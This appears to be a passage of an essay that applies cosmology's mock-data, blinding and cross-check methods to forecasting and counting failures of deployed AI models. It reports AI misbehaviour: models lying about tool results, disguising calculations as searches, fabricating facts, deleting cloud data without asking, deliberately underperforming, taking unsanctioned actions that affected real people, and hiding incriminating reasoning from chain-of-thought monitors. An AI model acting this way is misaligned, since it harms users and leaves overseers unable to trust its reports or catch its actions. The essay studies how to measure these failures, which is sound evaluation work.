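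The particles gather into dense clumps called haloes, which is where galaxies form. Simulating gas and stars throughout a survey's volume would take too much computing, so cosmologists usually add galaxies by a recipe. A common one puts a galaxy at the centre of each heavy enough halo and surrounds it with an average of

N = [(M − M₀)/M₁]^α

smaller ones. M is the halo's mass, and M₀, M₁ and α are adjustable. If α is 1 and M₀ is negligible, a halo ten times as heavy as M₁ gets ten small galaxies on average.

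The last step is to imitate the telescope. *A Unified Tracer Analysis of DESI DR2 Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (2026) describes 25 mocks of the DESI survey, each made from a simulated box more than nine billion light-years across. Each box is still too small to contain the survey, so the team stacked 27 copies of it in a cube and cut out the region that DESI observes. They also imitated how DESI assigns optical fibres to galaxies, because each fibre can reach only a small patch of sky and the telescope misses some galaxies that lie close together. The 27 copies contain the same structures, so each mock holds less independent information than a real survey of that size.

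### Checking an analysis against known answers

Analysts know the true parameters of a mock dataset because they chose them. If they analyse it as though it were real, they should recover those parameters.

One mock isn't enough to check this. *Constructing a Mock Galaxy Catalog for the All-sky SPECtroscopic Survey* (2026) notes that a single mock can't capture cosmic variance, the chance differences between one part of the universe and another. In an invented example, analysts make 100 mocks with a matter density of 0.300, and their estimates of it average 0.310 with a scatter of 0.020. A single estimate of 0.310 would look fine, since it is only half a standard error from the true value. But the average of 100 estimates has a standard error of just 0.002, so it is five standard errors too high. The analysis is biased, and it would probably bias the result from the real survey too.

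*UNIONS-3500 Weak Lensing* (2026) describes a survey that measures how gravity slightly distorts the shapes of distant galaxies. The team tested its analysis on 341 mocks. When they used the weighted average of the plausible parameter values as their best estimate, it was slightly off, though within 1σ. Using the most probable pair of values instead removed the offset but made the results scatter a little more. With only the real data, the team would have had two slightly different answers and no way to tell which method was better.

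Analysts can also add one complication at a time to see how much each matters. *Modelling Galaxy Clustering and Tomographic Galaxy-Galaxy Lensing with HSC Y3 and SDSS* (2025) compares such tests with a baseline analysis of mocks. The baseline result can differ from the true values because of imperfections in the model or because of projection effects, in which reducing a lopsided distribution over many parameters to one parameter shifts its peak.

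### When the simulator is wrong

An analysis can pass all these tests and still get the real universe wrong, because the simulator may share the analysis's mistakes. *Towards the LSST DESC pipeline for cosmology with galaxy clusters* (2026) describes a first test in which the team generated mock data with the same model that the analysis uses. This test is good at finding faults in the software that infers the parameters, and an analysis that fails it can't be trusted with anything harder. But if the simulator and the analysis both assume that clusters are 10% heavier than they really are, the error cancels in the test and still biases the results from real clusters.

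Mocks can also leave out a real problem. The UNIONS mocks contained no errors from the blurring of images by the telescope and atmosphere. The analysis correctly found none, but that doesn't show how well it would correct such errors if they were present.

Cosmologists try to keep their simulators realistic by tuning the galaxy recipes to observations. *Euclid. Populating a dark universe with galaxies using SciPIC* (2026) describes software that automatically adjusts the number, brightness, colour and position of simulated galaxies. The team checked the results against galaxy surveys and a simulation that includes gas.

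A simulator's agreement with observations is weaker evidence that it is accurate if it was tuned to match them. *Automated calibration of simulated galaxy catalogues for cosmological analyses* (2025) reports that its software could match mock catalogues to observations under both ΛCDM and a modified theory of gravity. At least one of those theories must be wrong, but adjusting the galaxies hid the error. A simulator is therefore more convincing if it also predicts observations that nobody used to tune it.

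### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

OpenAI's deployment simulation, published in June 2026, starts from real conversations. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described before, and add any to the list.
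4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind, then count how often it occurs. This share is the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, apply the same graders to its real conversations and compare.

They simulate only one reply per conversation, because early trials with several turns gave no meaningful improvement. A GPT-5 model does the grading.

The study used 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of all 20 kinds of failure it tracked. It improved the simulation and revised these forecasts after the model's release, but before any of its members had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

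### Forecasts and outcomes

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. That accuracy is useful, but the correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some failures are hundreds of times as common as others in every model. Anyone who knew which failures were usually common would also get a high correlation.

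Forecasting whether a failure will become more or less common is harder. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, and deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12. A baseline built from difficult prompts, real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, was right in 7. (OpenAI warns in GPT-5.4's system card that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic.) Three of the baseline's six misses were ties on extremism, where no model had failed on the difficult prompts. The simulation's only miss was predicting that sexual content would become rarer in GPT-5.2, when it rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

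Of the 14 smaller changes, the simulation predicted the direction of 8 correctly and the baseline 9, about as many as expected from guessing. Small changes matter less, though, and some may be mostly noise.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 include some of the method's best and worst results. The rates here are per 100,000 turns.

| Failure | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
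|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools (misstating or inventing a tool's results) more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and the forecast was within 5%.

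Over all 20 categories, however, that simple assumption did about as well as the simulation. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9, and it did not win on the average score that the team had chosen in advance. Williams and colleagues reasonably care most about the large changes, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories those will be. Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were too low, which is the more dangerous error, and 7 were too high.

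The simulation's worst error was on calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 presented calculations as web searches. It predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear in GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 21 times the prediction and three times the rate in GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

### Separating the two sources of error

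Write h for everything in a conversation up to the next reply. The failure rate of a new model X is then

rate(X) = Σ_h P(failure | X, h) P_X(h),

where P_X(h) is how often users of X reach the point h. A simulation can get either factor wrong. It takes its conversations from the old model Y, so it uses P_Y(h) in place of P_X(h). It also runs X in a copy of the product, where X may behave differently than in the product itself.

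Williams and colleagues separated the two errors by replaying GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations. In that replay the model and the conversations are both right, so any difference from the actual rate comes from the copy. They then compared it with the replay on GPT-5.2's conversations, which used the same model and the same copy. The forecast error is the product of the two:

forecast / actual = (replay on old conversations / replay on new ones) × (replay on new ones / actual).

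The factors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other below. With a perfect copy, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so flaws in the copy must account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking error. The team suspects the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the product's, a mismatch they have since corrected.

This is encouraging for the method, because software is easier to fix than a wrong guess about what users will do. But the small error from old conversations was measured between two similar models. Williams and colleagues say it isn't evidence that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do. They also found that failure rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of that.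 Using only the latest conversations might help.

Replaying a released model on its own conversations resembles testing a cosmological analysis on mock data, because the answer is known beforehand. It is a stronger test in one way, because it checks the simulator against reality. Cosmologists can check an analysis on a simulated universe with known parameters, but they have no real universe with known parameters to check the simulator against. A developer has measured failure rates from a real deployment, and can check the simulator before each new release by replaying the current model.

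### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's behaviour also depends on files, servers and other things outside the conversation, so Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, by the company's own employees.

The simulated run was mistaken for the real one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had no aids, and in 49.5% when it had access to the original run, the code and other records. Each aid helped on its own, and the gains were cumulative. The original run was useful partly because it recorded when a service had failed, and unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave. The original run is less useful when the new model acts very differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs the forecast.

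The judge and the simulator were both GPT-5.4, so a stronger judge might have detected differences that this one missed. Comparing failure rates is a more direct test. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 with simulated tools, the misbehaviour rates were roughly within the error bars of the real rates.

OpenAI has kept using the method, and its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists it alongside the monitoring of training and internal use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol each completed the final turn of the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, and it remained when OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model had mentioned that it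 might be in a test.

But the same gap could appear if the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. The monitor judges misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and according to the same system card, Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. To take invented percentages, if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the corrected counts would be 91 and 85. However, OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes mostly from tests that pushed it to do so. Astra may well be the safer model, but we can't say by how much without knowing what share of each model's misbehaviour the monitor catches.

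### Replays with public conversations

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which would have less of a given failure.

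In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat rates and those in real use. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate on WildChat as in real use, although the original conversations were with models released years before the behavior appeared. A replay can therefore reveal a failure that never occurred in the original log, if the log contains the kind of request that triggers it.

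WildChat contains few requests like those people now give to agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of failure most closely connected with agents as for the rest. Calculator hacking is one of those six, so the success with GPT-5.1 was not typical of the group.

Public conversations also let researchers compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of them with 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's set of artificial test conversations, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). Petri is designed to provoke severe misbehaviour, so the agreement might mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about dangerous tendencies,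 or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

### An intervention made offline

A replay is an intervention because it changes the model while keeping the conversation fixed. Williams and colleagues follow earlier work that treats changes to deployed systems as interventions. When Astra and Sol receive the same tasks, a difference between them can't be explained by one model having had harder tasks, as it could be in ordinary logs. A bad reply also does no harm, since replies go to a grader instead of a user.

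Cosmologists can intervene only on simulated universes. They can change the matter density, keep the same initial random numbers and see what happens, but the physics in the simulation limits how accurate the result can be. In simulated deployments, OpenAI runs the actual model and simulates only its surroundings, so it doesn't need a theory of how the model works. The equivalent in cosmology would be to rerun the expansion of the real early universe with a different kind of dark energy.

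The AI intervention is narrower than a release, though, because it changes only one reply in a conversation that the old model has already shaped. If a new model slowly encouraged a user's delusion over 50 messages, a replay would start from a conversation in which that hadn't happened. The early multi-turn trials suggest that this limitation makes little difference for the failures OpenAI tracks, but it could matter for others.

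A more serious limit is that the method can miss rare failures. OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and Williams and colleagues accept that a million replays would probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Generating many replies to each conversation would help only if the sample includes conversations that can lead to the failure.

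Rare objects in cosmology are easier to simulate than rare AI failures. Cosmologists can simulate a larger volume and find more of the heaviest galaxy clusters, because gravity works the same way in the added space. A developer can replay more old conversations, but none of them will contain what people do only once a more capable model exists. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, it failed in new ways that the pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used those failures to build new evaluations.

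## Blind analysis and independent checks

Tests on simulated data can reveal many faults in an analysis, but people still have to decide when to stop looking for them. Suppose a team expects an answer of 70 and gets 76. It searches for mistakes, finds one that had pushed the answer up, corrects it, gets 71, and stops. There may still be a mistake that pushed the answer down. The correction was right, but stopping there biases the published answer toward the team's expectation.

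This bias can occur in any science, but researchers can usually repeat the experiment and get new data. An article in The Conversation argues that the bias is especially harmful in cosmology because there is only one universe to measure.

The evidence that cosmologists have done this is suggestive but mixed. *On the measurement of cosmological parameters* (2011) compared values published between 1990 and 2010 with the values accepted at the end of that period. Of the 28 most recent measurements of the dark-energy density, only 2 were more than one standard error from the accepted value, when about 9 should have been. If the measurements were independent and their error bars correct, the chance of so few being that far off would be about 1 in 460. But the error bars may have been too wide. Across all the parameters, by contrast, too many measurements were far off, with 19% more than two standard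 errors from the accepted value instead of the expected 5%.

### Hiding the answer

In a blind analysis, researchers fix every choice before they see the result. In the simplest method, software adds a secret number to the final answer. *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* (2025), a study of galaxy clusters, shifted each cosmological parameter by a random amount of up to 5σ. Muir, Bernstein and colleagues (2019), in *Blinding multiprobe cosmological experiments*, consider this method weak protection. Anyone who forgets to run the blinding code sees the real answer, and an analyst who knows the data well may guess it from a plot.

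DESI's team therefore disguised the galaxy catalogue itself. Andrade, Mena-Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Validating the Galaxy and Quasar Catalog-Level Blinding Scheme*, describe the procedure:

1. Generate 1,000 random pairs of the dark-energy parameters w₀ and wa, and pick one pair at random without disclosing it.
2. Convert each galaxy's redshift into a distance, using the hidden pair.
3. Convert that distance back into a redshift, using the standard model.
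4. Give the analysts the altered redshifts.

If the hidden model had w = −0.9 at all times, for example, a galaxy at a redshift of 0.5 would appear in the catalogue at about 0.491. Every galaxy at that redshift would shift by the same amount, so the BAO pattern would survive, but analysts who measured it would get the wrong distance. The team limited the changes in distance to 3%, roughly the precision of earlier surveys. It also made a further adjustment to disguise how fast cosmic structure grows. For DESI's second data release, the team finished its checklist of tests and revealed the true BAO results in December 2024, according to *Validation of the DESI DR2 Measurements of Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (2025).

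DES is harder to blind because it combines several kinds of measurement, and changing one of them alone would make it clash with the others. Muir and colleagues solve this by altering all of them together:

blinded value = measured value + d(Θ + ΔΘ) − d(Θ).

Here d(Θ) is the theoretical prediction for that measurement given cosmological parameters Θ, and ΔΘ is the secret shift. The altered data look much as they would in a universe with slightly different parameters. Two measurements that disagreed because of a mistake still disagree after the shift, so analysts can find the mistake without learning what parameter values the real data give.

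*Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) used this method as the middle of three layers of blinding. The team also multiplied the measured distortions of galaxy shapes by a secret factor between 0.9 and 1.1, and hid the final parameter values. It removed each layer only after the data had passed tests chosen in advance. At the last layer several tests failed, seemingly because of one of the six groups of foreground galaxies. The team could not find the cause, so it dropped that group, and looked at the answer once the remaining data passed. Including the group would have made no meaningful difference to the answer, but the team did not know that when it decided. If the team had already seen the answer, readers might reasonably have wondered whether it dropped the group to improve the result.

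Blinding can also hinder an analysis. *Status of the S₈ Tension* (2026) quotes one survey team's complaint that disguising its catalogue had "hampered the diagnosis of subtle systematic effects". Blinding can fail by accident too. In the *UNIONS-3500 Weak Lensing* series, the cosmology papers' lead authors saw their results too early. They also found a software bug only after the official unblinding. They disclosed both problems and say that neither affected their choices.

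Blinding also does not remove an error that nobody has noticed. Popovic and colleagues followed the same unblinding rules as the earlier DES supernova analysis, but they had to correct that analysis's calibration, and the correction weakened its evidence for evolving dark energy.

The tests also depend on assumptions. Muir and colleagues note that comparing near and distant supernovae is a good check for errors if the assumed cosmology is right. In 1998, anyone who assumed there was no Λ would have seen that check fail, even though the mismatch was evidence for Λ.

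### Twenty tests and one surprise

A team that runs many tests should expect some to fail by chance. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

To keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%, the team could require each test to reach 0.05/20, or 0.0025. Tests often share data, which changes this calculation. *Lensing Without Borders* (2025), a study using DESI galaxies, simulated a million sets of random noise and found that chance would produce at least one 3σ deviation about 3% of the time in a group of 15 measurements and 10% in a group of 60. If the measurements had been independent, the figures would have been 4% and 15%.

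Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. When they search a range of masses for a new particle, the local p-value is the chance of a bump at least that large at one particular mass, and the global p-value is the chance of one anywhere in the range. Here the local value is 5% and the global value is 64%. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) notes that deciding how wide the search was takes scientific judgement as well as statistics. The suspiciously consistent dark-energy measurements, for example, concerned one parameter out of about a dozen. A coincidence with a 1 in 460 chance of occurring in a single parameter has about a 1 in 40 chance of occurring in at least one of twelve.

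The number of chances to find something odd is hardest to count when nobody planned the search. People noticed Stephen Hawking's initials in a map of the microwave background. *Seven-Year Wilkinson Microwave Anisotropy Probe (WMAP) Observations* (2010) explains that the chance of those letters appearing in that place and alignment is tiny, but nobody had chosen the letters or the place beforehand. *Large-Angle Anomalies in the Microwave Background* (2010) describes more serious oddities, for which somebody also noticed a feature first and then devised a statistic to measure how odd it was. It still advises against dismissing all of them, because there are few other ways to test the universe on its largest scales.

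Log analysts face the same temptation, because a log can be split by language, country, topic, tool and time of day, and one of those groups will probably have a startling failure rate. But analysts can wait for more data, which cosmologists can't do for the largest patterns in the sky. If coding questions in one language seem to fail unusually often in March, an analyst can test that one claim on April's log. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) points out that such a repeat has little or no look-elsewhere effect, because the first result specifies where to look.

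### What OpenAI wrote down beforehand

Preregistration means publicly recording the hypotheses and the analysis before seeing the data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that AI research especially needs it because rerunning an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies. People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, which is called anchoring. Vaccaro tested whether language models do the same, using 2,430 versions of one experiment that differed in the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers, among other things. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher who reported only one version could have reached almost any conclusion.

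Williams and colleagues preregistered their forecasts of GPT-5.4's failure rates. They planned to compare the forecasts with two alternatives, one assuming that the previous model's rates would continue and the other based on difficult prompts. Testing 20 kinds of failure separately would have invited the 64% problem, so each comparison used a single average over categories. Each p-value is the chance of an average at least that favourable to the simulation if, in every category, either method were equally likely to have come out ahead by the observed margin. They published three versions of the result:

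| Version | What had changed | p-value against the previous model's rates | p-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 6 March 2026, before release | – | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised, 20 April, after release | More realistic simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, after the team saw the outcomes | Two errors in the alternatives fixed | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The April revision changed the forecasts but not the hypotheses, the categories or the statistical tests, and nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day.

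The team then found two mistakes. One had made the estimates from difficult prompts worse than they should have been. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7. GPT-5.4's actual rate was 322.3, and the simulation had forecast 127.2, so the simulation looked better than the alternative with the wrong figure but much worse with the right one. Correcting this error accounts for the whole change from 0.20 to 0.66.

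No version gives good evidence that the simulation beats assuming nothing will change. The evidence that it beats difficult prompts is better but still weak. The p-value of 0.006 came from blind forecasts, but the comparison was faulty. The comparison behind the p-value of 0.047 is sound, but the team repaired it after seeing the outcomes, and Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory. A p-value of 0.047 would also miss the 0.025 threshold that each test would have to meet if the two shared a 5% error allowance.

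Both corrections made OpenAI's own method look worse, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain them. Readers could not have learned this from the final p-values alone. The record can't show whether other mistakes remain, and outsiders can't check the team's claim that nobody looked at the results early.

A developer comparing two models could borrow more from DESI by labelling their logs A and B and not telling the analysts which model is which until they have fixed the grading instructions and decided which conversations to exclude. This would work less well if the analysts could recognise a model by its style.

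### Two routes to the expansion rate

Blinding protects an analysis from the analysts' expectations. Measuring the same quantity in a different way can reveal errors they never suspected. Cosmologists have measured the Hubble constant, H₀, the universe's current expansion rate, in different ways, and the results disagree.

One route to the Hubble constant starts with a few nearby distances, which astronomers measure by geometry and use to calibrate pulsating stars called Cepheids. They then use Cepheids to find the true brightness of type Ia supernovae (the quantity M that cancelled out of the dark-energy measurements), and use the supernovae to measure distances to faraway galaxies. This is the distance ladder. *The Local Distance Network* (2025) combined the ladder with other local methods, accounting for the data they share. *The Hubble tension* (2026), a review of the past decade, gives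 the result as 73.50 ± 0.81 kilometres per second per megaparsec.

In the other route, cosmologists fit ΛCDM to the microwave background and calculate how fast the universe should be expanding now. The Year 6 DES paper combines three experiments and obtains 66.7, with an uncertainty of less than 1. Adding BAO measurements gives 68.17 ± 0.28, according to *Cosmology since the first Astro/Cosmo Moriond meeting* (2026). The decade review puts the disagreement between the local and microwave background values at 7.1σ, far too large to be due to chance.

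Earlier measurements of 70.5 ± 1.6 and 73.8 ± 2.4 differed by only slightly more than their combined uncertainty, so the gap did not look alarming at first. Better data shrank the error bars, but the two values did not converge.

ΛCDM may be missing something, such as extra energy in the young universe, known as early dark energy. This energy would have made the universe expand faster, leaving sound waves less time to travel. The BAO ruler would then be shorter than cosmologists think, so the same angle on the sky would imply shorter distances and a higher H₀. To close the gap, the ruler would have to be about 8% shorter. The Moriond review says that no convincing solution of any kind has emerged, and that an unrecognised error in the Cepheid measurements remains possible.

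Some evidence supports that. One team replaced Cepheids with red giant stars, which reach a predictable maximum brightness. The team got 70.4 ± 1.9, which is consistent with the microwave background. *Late Time Dynamical Dark Energy and the CMB-Distance Ladder Tension* (2026) says that astronomers have not yet agreed on the ladder.

Methods that avoid the ladder are therefore valuable. When a gravitational lens makes several images of a flickering quasar, each flicker arrives at different times in different images, and the delays depend on H₀. *TDCOSMO 2026* (2026) combines these delays with two other methods that don't use the ladder, and finds a value of H₀ that differs by 2.7σ from the microwave background value. An error in the Cepheids could not have caused this difference, although 2.7σ is much weaker evidence than 7.1σ.

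Agreement between two measurements is weaker evidence when they share an assumption. Cosmologists can get H₀ from BAO without using the microwave background by calculating the length of the BAO ruler from the light elements made in the first minutes after the Big Bang. The Year 6 DES paper reports 67.8 ± 0.7 using this method, close to the microwave background's value. But both values rely on the same physics for the ruler's length, so early dark energy could make both wrong.

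### Counting the failures that nobody found

For AI failures, the separate routes could be automated graders, user reports and human audits. A grader reads the transcript, a user sees what happened afterwards, and an auditor can check facts or inspect files. If the failure rate measured by the graders fell while user complaints stayed level, the model might have become better at hiding its mistakes, or publicity might have made users more likely to complain. As with the Hubble constant, the disagreement would be a reason to investigate, though it wouldn't show which route was wrong.

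Two routes can also give an estimate of what both missed. Ecologists do this by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch, so the method is called capture–recapture. Suppose a grader finds 40 failures in a month's log and user reports reveal 30, all confirmed by hand, with 12 on both lists. Users reported 12 of the grader's 40, or 30%. If they reported 30% of all failures, their 30 reports imply a total of

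N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100.

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different failures, so about 42 went unnoticed. Chance alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 19. The method soon becomes unusable as failures get rarer. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes two AI reviewers that found no defects in common, which left the formula dividing by zero.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies such methods to deaths in Gaza, lists the assumptions: the population does not change between counts, every member is equally likely to be counted, the two counts are independent, and the records are matched correctly. Logs could violate any of these. If analysts failed to match two complaints to the right transcripts, the overlap would fall from 12 to 10 and the estimate would rise to 120.

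Independence is the most worrying assumption. Suppose there were 200 failures, 100 conspicuous and 100 subtle, and neither the grader nor the users noticed any of the subtle ones. The grader finds 40% of the conspicuous failures and users report 30%, so the lists have 40 and 30 entries, with 12 in common. The estimate is again 100, half the true number. If each route had been equally likely to catch any of the 200, the expected overlap between lists of those lengths would have been only 6, and the formula would have given 200.

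Real detectors do share blind spots. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested programs that detect text written by AI. One, Pangram 4, missed 36% of the texts that another program from the same developer had missed, but only 4% of those the other had caught. The researchers left Pangram 4 out of their estimate of AI text because including it would have counted much the same evidence twice. The remaining detectors' misses were also moderately correlated, so the researchers warn that their estimate is probably too low. Adding a human reviewer doesn't guarantee independence either, because the reviewer and a second model may both rely on the same incorrect reference (*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, 2026).

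The estimate will instead be too high if graders mostly catch false statements and users mostly report lost files, because the two lists will hardly overlap.

A random audit avoids part of the problem, because a random draw is as likely to include a subtle failure as a conspicuous one. But auditors still have to recognise the failure, and they need a very large sample if failures are rare.

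## Whether deployed AI systems meet the conditions cosmology relies on

Blinding and independent checks can improve almost any count. Anyone who hopes for more from cosmology, such as knowledge of failures too dangerous to test, needs an argument that its methods will work on deployed AI systems. One such argument has four premises:

1. Some AI failures can't be triggered safely.
2. Cosmologists have gained reliable knowledge without intervening in what they study.
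3. Their methods can be separated from their subject.
4. Deployment logs meet the conditions those methods need.

If all four hold, evaluators can learn about dangerous failures much as cosmologists learn about the universe.

### Failures that nobody should trigger

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) supports the first premise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI ran the test with safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

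A sceptic can answer that internet access made this possible, and that AISI no longer allows it by default. Evaluators also don't usually need the full catastrophe to occur. For example, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

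But that simulation works because engineers know how cars brake, skid and collide. Nobody can simulate a company's staff, or thousands of agents working together for months, that well. The first premise therefore still holds for failures whose danger depends on surroundings that nobody can copy.

### The laws cosmologists borrowed

Cosmologists rely heavily on other people's experiments, since they have never altered the expansion of the universe themselves. Physicists measured the wavelengths of hydrogen's light in laboratories. Their laboratory studies of nuclear reactions let cosmologists calculate how much helium the hot early universe should have made. Astronomers tested general relativity within the solar system, on Mercury's orbit and on starlight that passes close to the Sun. According to Ellis, cosmologists then assume that the laws of physics are the same everywhere, apply Einstein's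 equations everywhere, and so work out the history of the universe from local physics.

This is a serious objection to the second premise, because it means the laws came from experiments and observations supplied only the circumstances in which those laws operated. By that standard, deployment logs alone would never be enough.

One reply is that applying laws tested in the solar system to the whole universe was a gamble that observations had to justify. The observable universe is about 10¹⁴ times as wide as the solar system, and a law can fail when extended much less far than that. Ferreira and colleagues list predictions that astronomers later confirmed. In the 1980s, for example, theorists who assumed a large amount of cold dark matter calculated the relative heights of the peaks in a graph of the microwave background's unevenness. Satellite measurements have since matched the predicted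 ratios.

Another reply is that cosmologists added dark matter, dark energy and inflation without laboratory evidence, because the borrowed laws, applied to ordinary matter alone, didn't fit what astronomers saw. So observation can reveal something that experiments had missed. But these are the least understood parts of the standard model, and Ferreira and colleagues mention critics who deny that they exist. Ellis warns that physicists have limited means of testing the physics of the earliest moments. Cosmologists' conclusions are most secure where laboratory physics applies, as it does to helium.

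The second premise is therefore true if "without intervening" refers to the universe as a whole. Unlike cosmologists, evaluators can experiment on the very system they study, as OpenAI did when it exposed GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance. They can also combine such experiments with logs, which show how often a hazard occurs in ordinary use. But evaluators lack a reason to expect a result from one model to hold for the next, as the law of gravity observed near the Sun turned out to hold everywhere.

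### What remains without the physics

The objection to the third premise is that evaluators could learn selection functions, blinding and corrections for multiple tests from any good statistician, because these methods have little to do with galaxies. The distinctively cosmological method is to infer the history of the universe from redshifts and distances using a theory of gravity, and evaluators can't use that.

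Waymo's statisticians provide some evidence for the first half. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation*, estimate how often new driving software would cause incidents such as traffic jams. They start from a log that may contain tens of millions of miles. A machine-learning model picks out promising stretches, a simulator replays these with the new software, and people review some of the possible incidents. If stretch i has a probability sᵢ of being simulated and a probability hᵢ of then going to review, the estimated number of incidents is

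θ̂ = Σ 1/(sᵢhᵢ),

where the sum covers the incidents that reviewers confirm. An incident from a stretch with a 1 in 50 chance of simulation and a 1 in 4 chance of review stands for 200 incidents. This is the same correction that Pinterest and astronomers make, and statisticians call it the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a paper from 1952.

The mathematics transfers to AI evaluation, but it isn't specific to cosmology. Cosmologists can still offer practical experience, since they have spent decades working out how to insert artificial signals, disguise a catalogue and decide when to look at the answer. An evaluator can copy those routines without knowing any physics.

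The methods differ in how much they assume. Blinding assumes only that analysts have choices to make and that the answer might sway them. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator assumes that every real incident had some chance of selection, so Chen and colleagues have to assume that their simulator and automatic search catch every one. Predicting the number of the heaviest galaxy clusters assumes a whole theory of how cosmic structure grows. In general, methods that can tell us more about things nobody has seen require more to be true of the subject. Three such conditions matter most for deployment logs.

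### Do the laws stay the same?

According to the cosmological principle, the universe is the same in every place and every direction when averaged over large enough regions. Supporters of the steady-state theory extended this to all times. In Big Bang cosmology, the universe can change over time under laws that stay fixed.

Astronomers can test these assumptions. Different kinds of spectral lines depend differently on the constants of nature, so if the constants had been different in a distant galaxy, its lines wouldn't all have the same redshift. To test whether the universe looks the same in every direction, astronomers compare the microwave background across the sky. After allowing for our own motion, they find that its temperature varies by only about one part in 100,000.

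Testing whether places are alike is harder, because we observe from only one. One method uses the distance D_M and the expansion rate H, which astronomers can measure separately. In any universe that obeys the principle, they give the curvature of space:

Ω_k = [(H D_M′ / c)² − 1] / (H₀ D_M / c)²,

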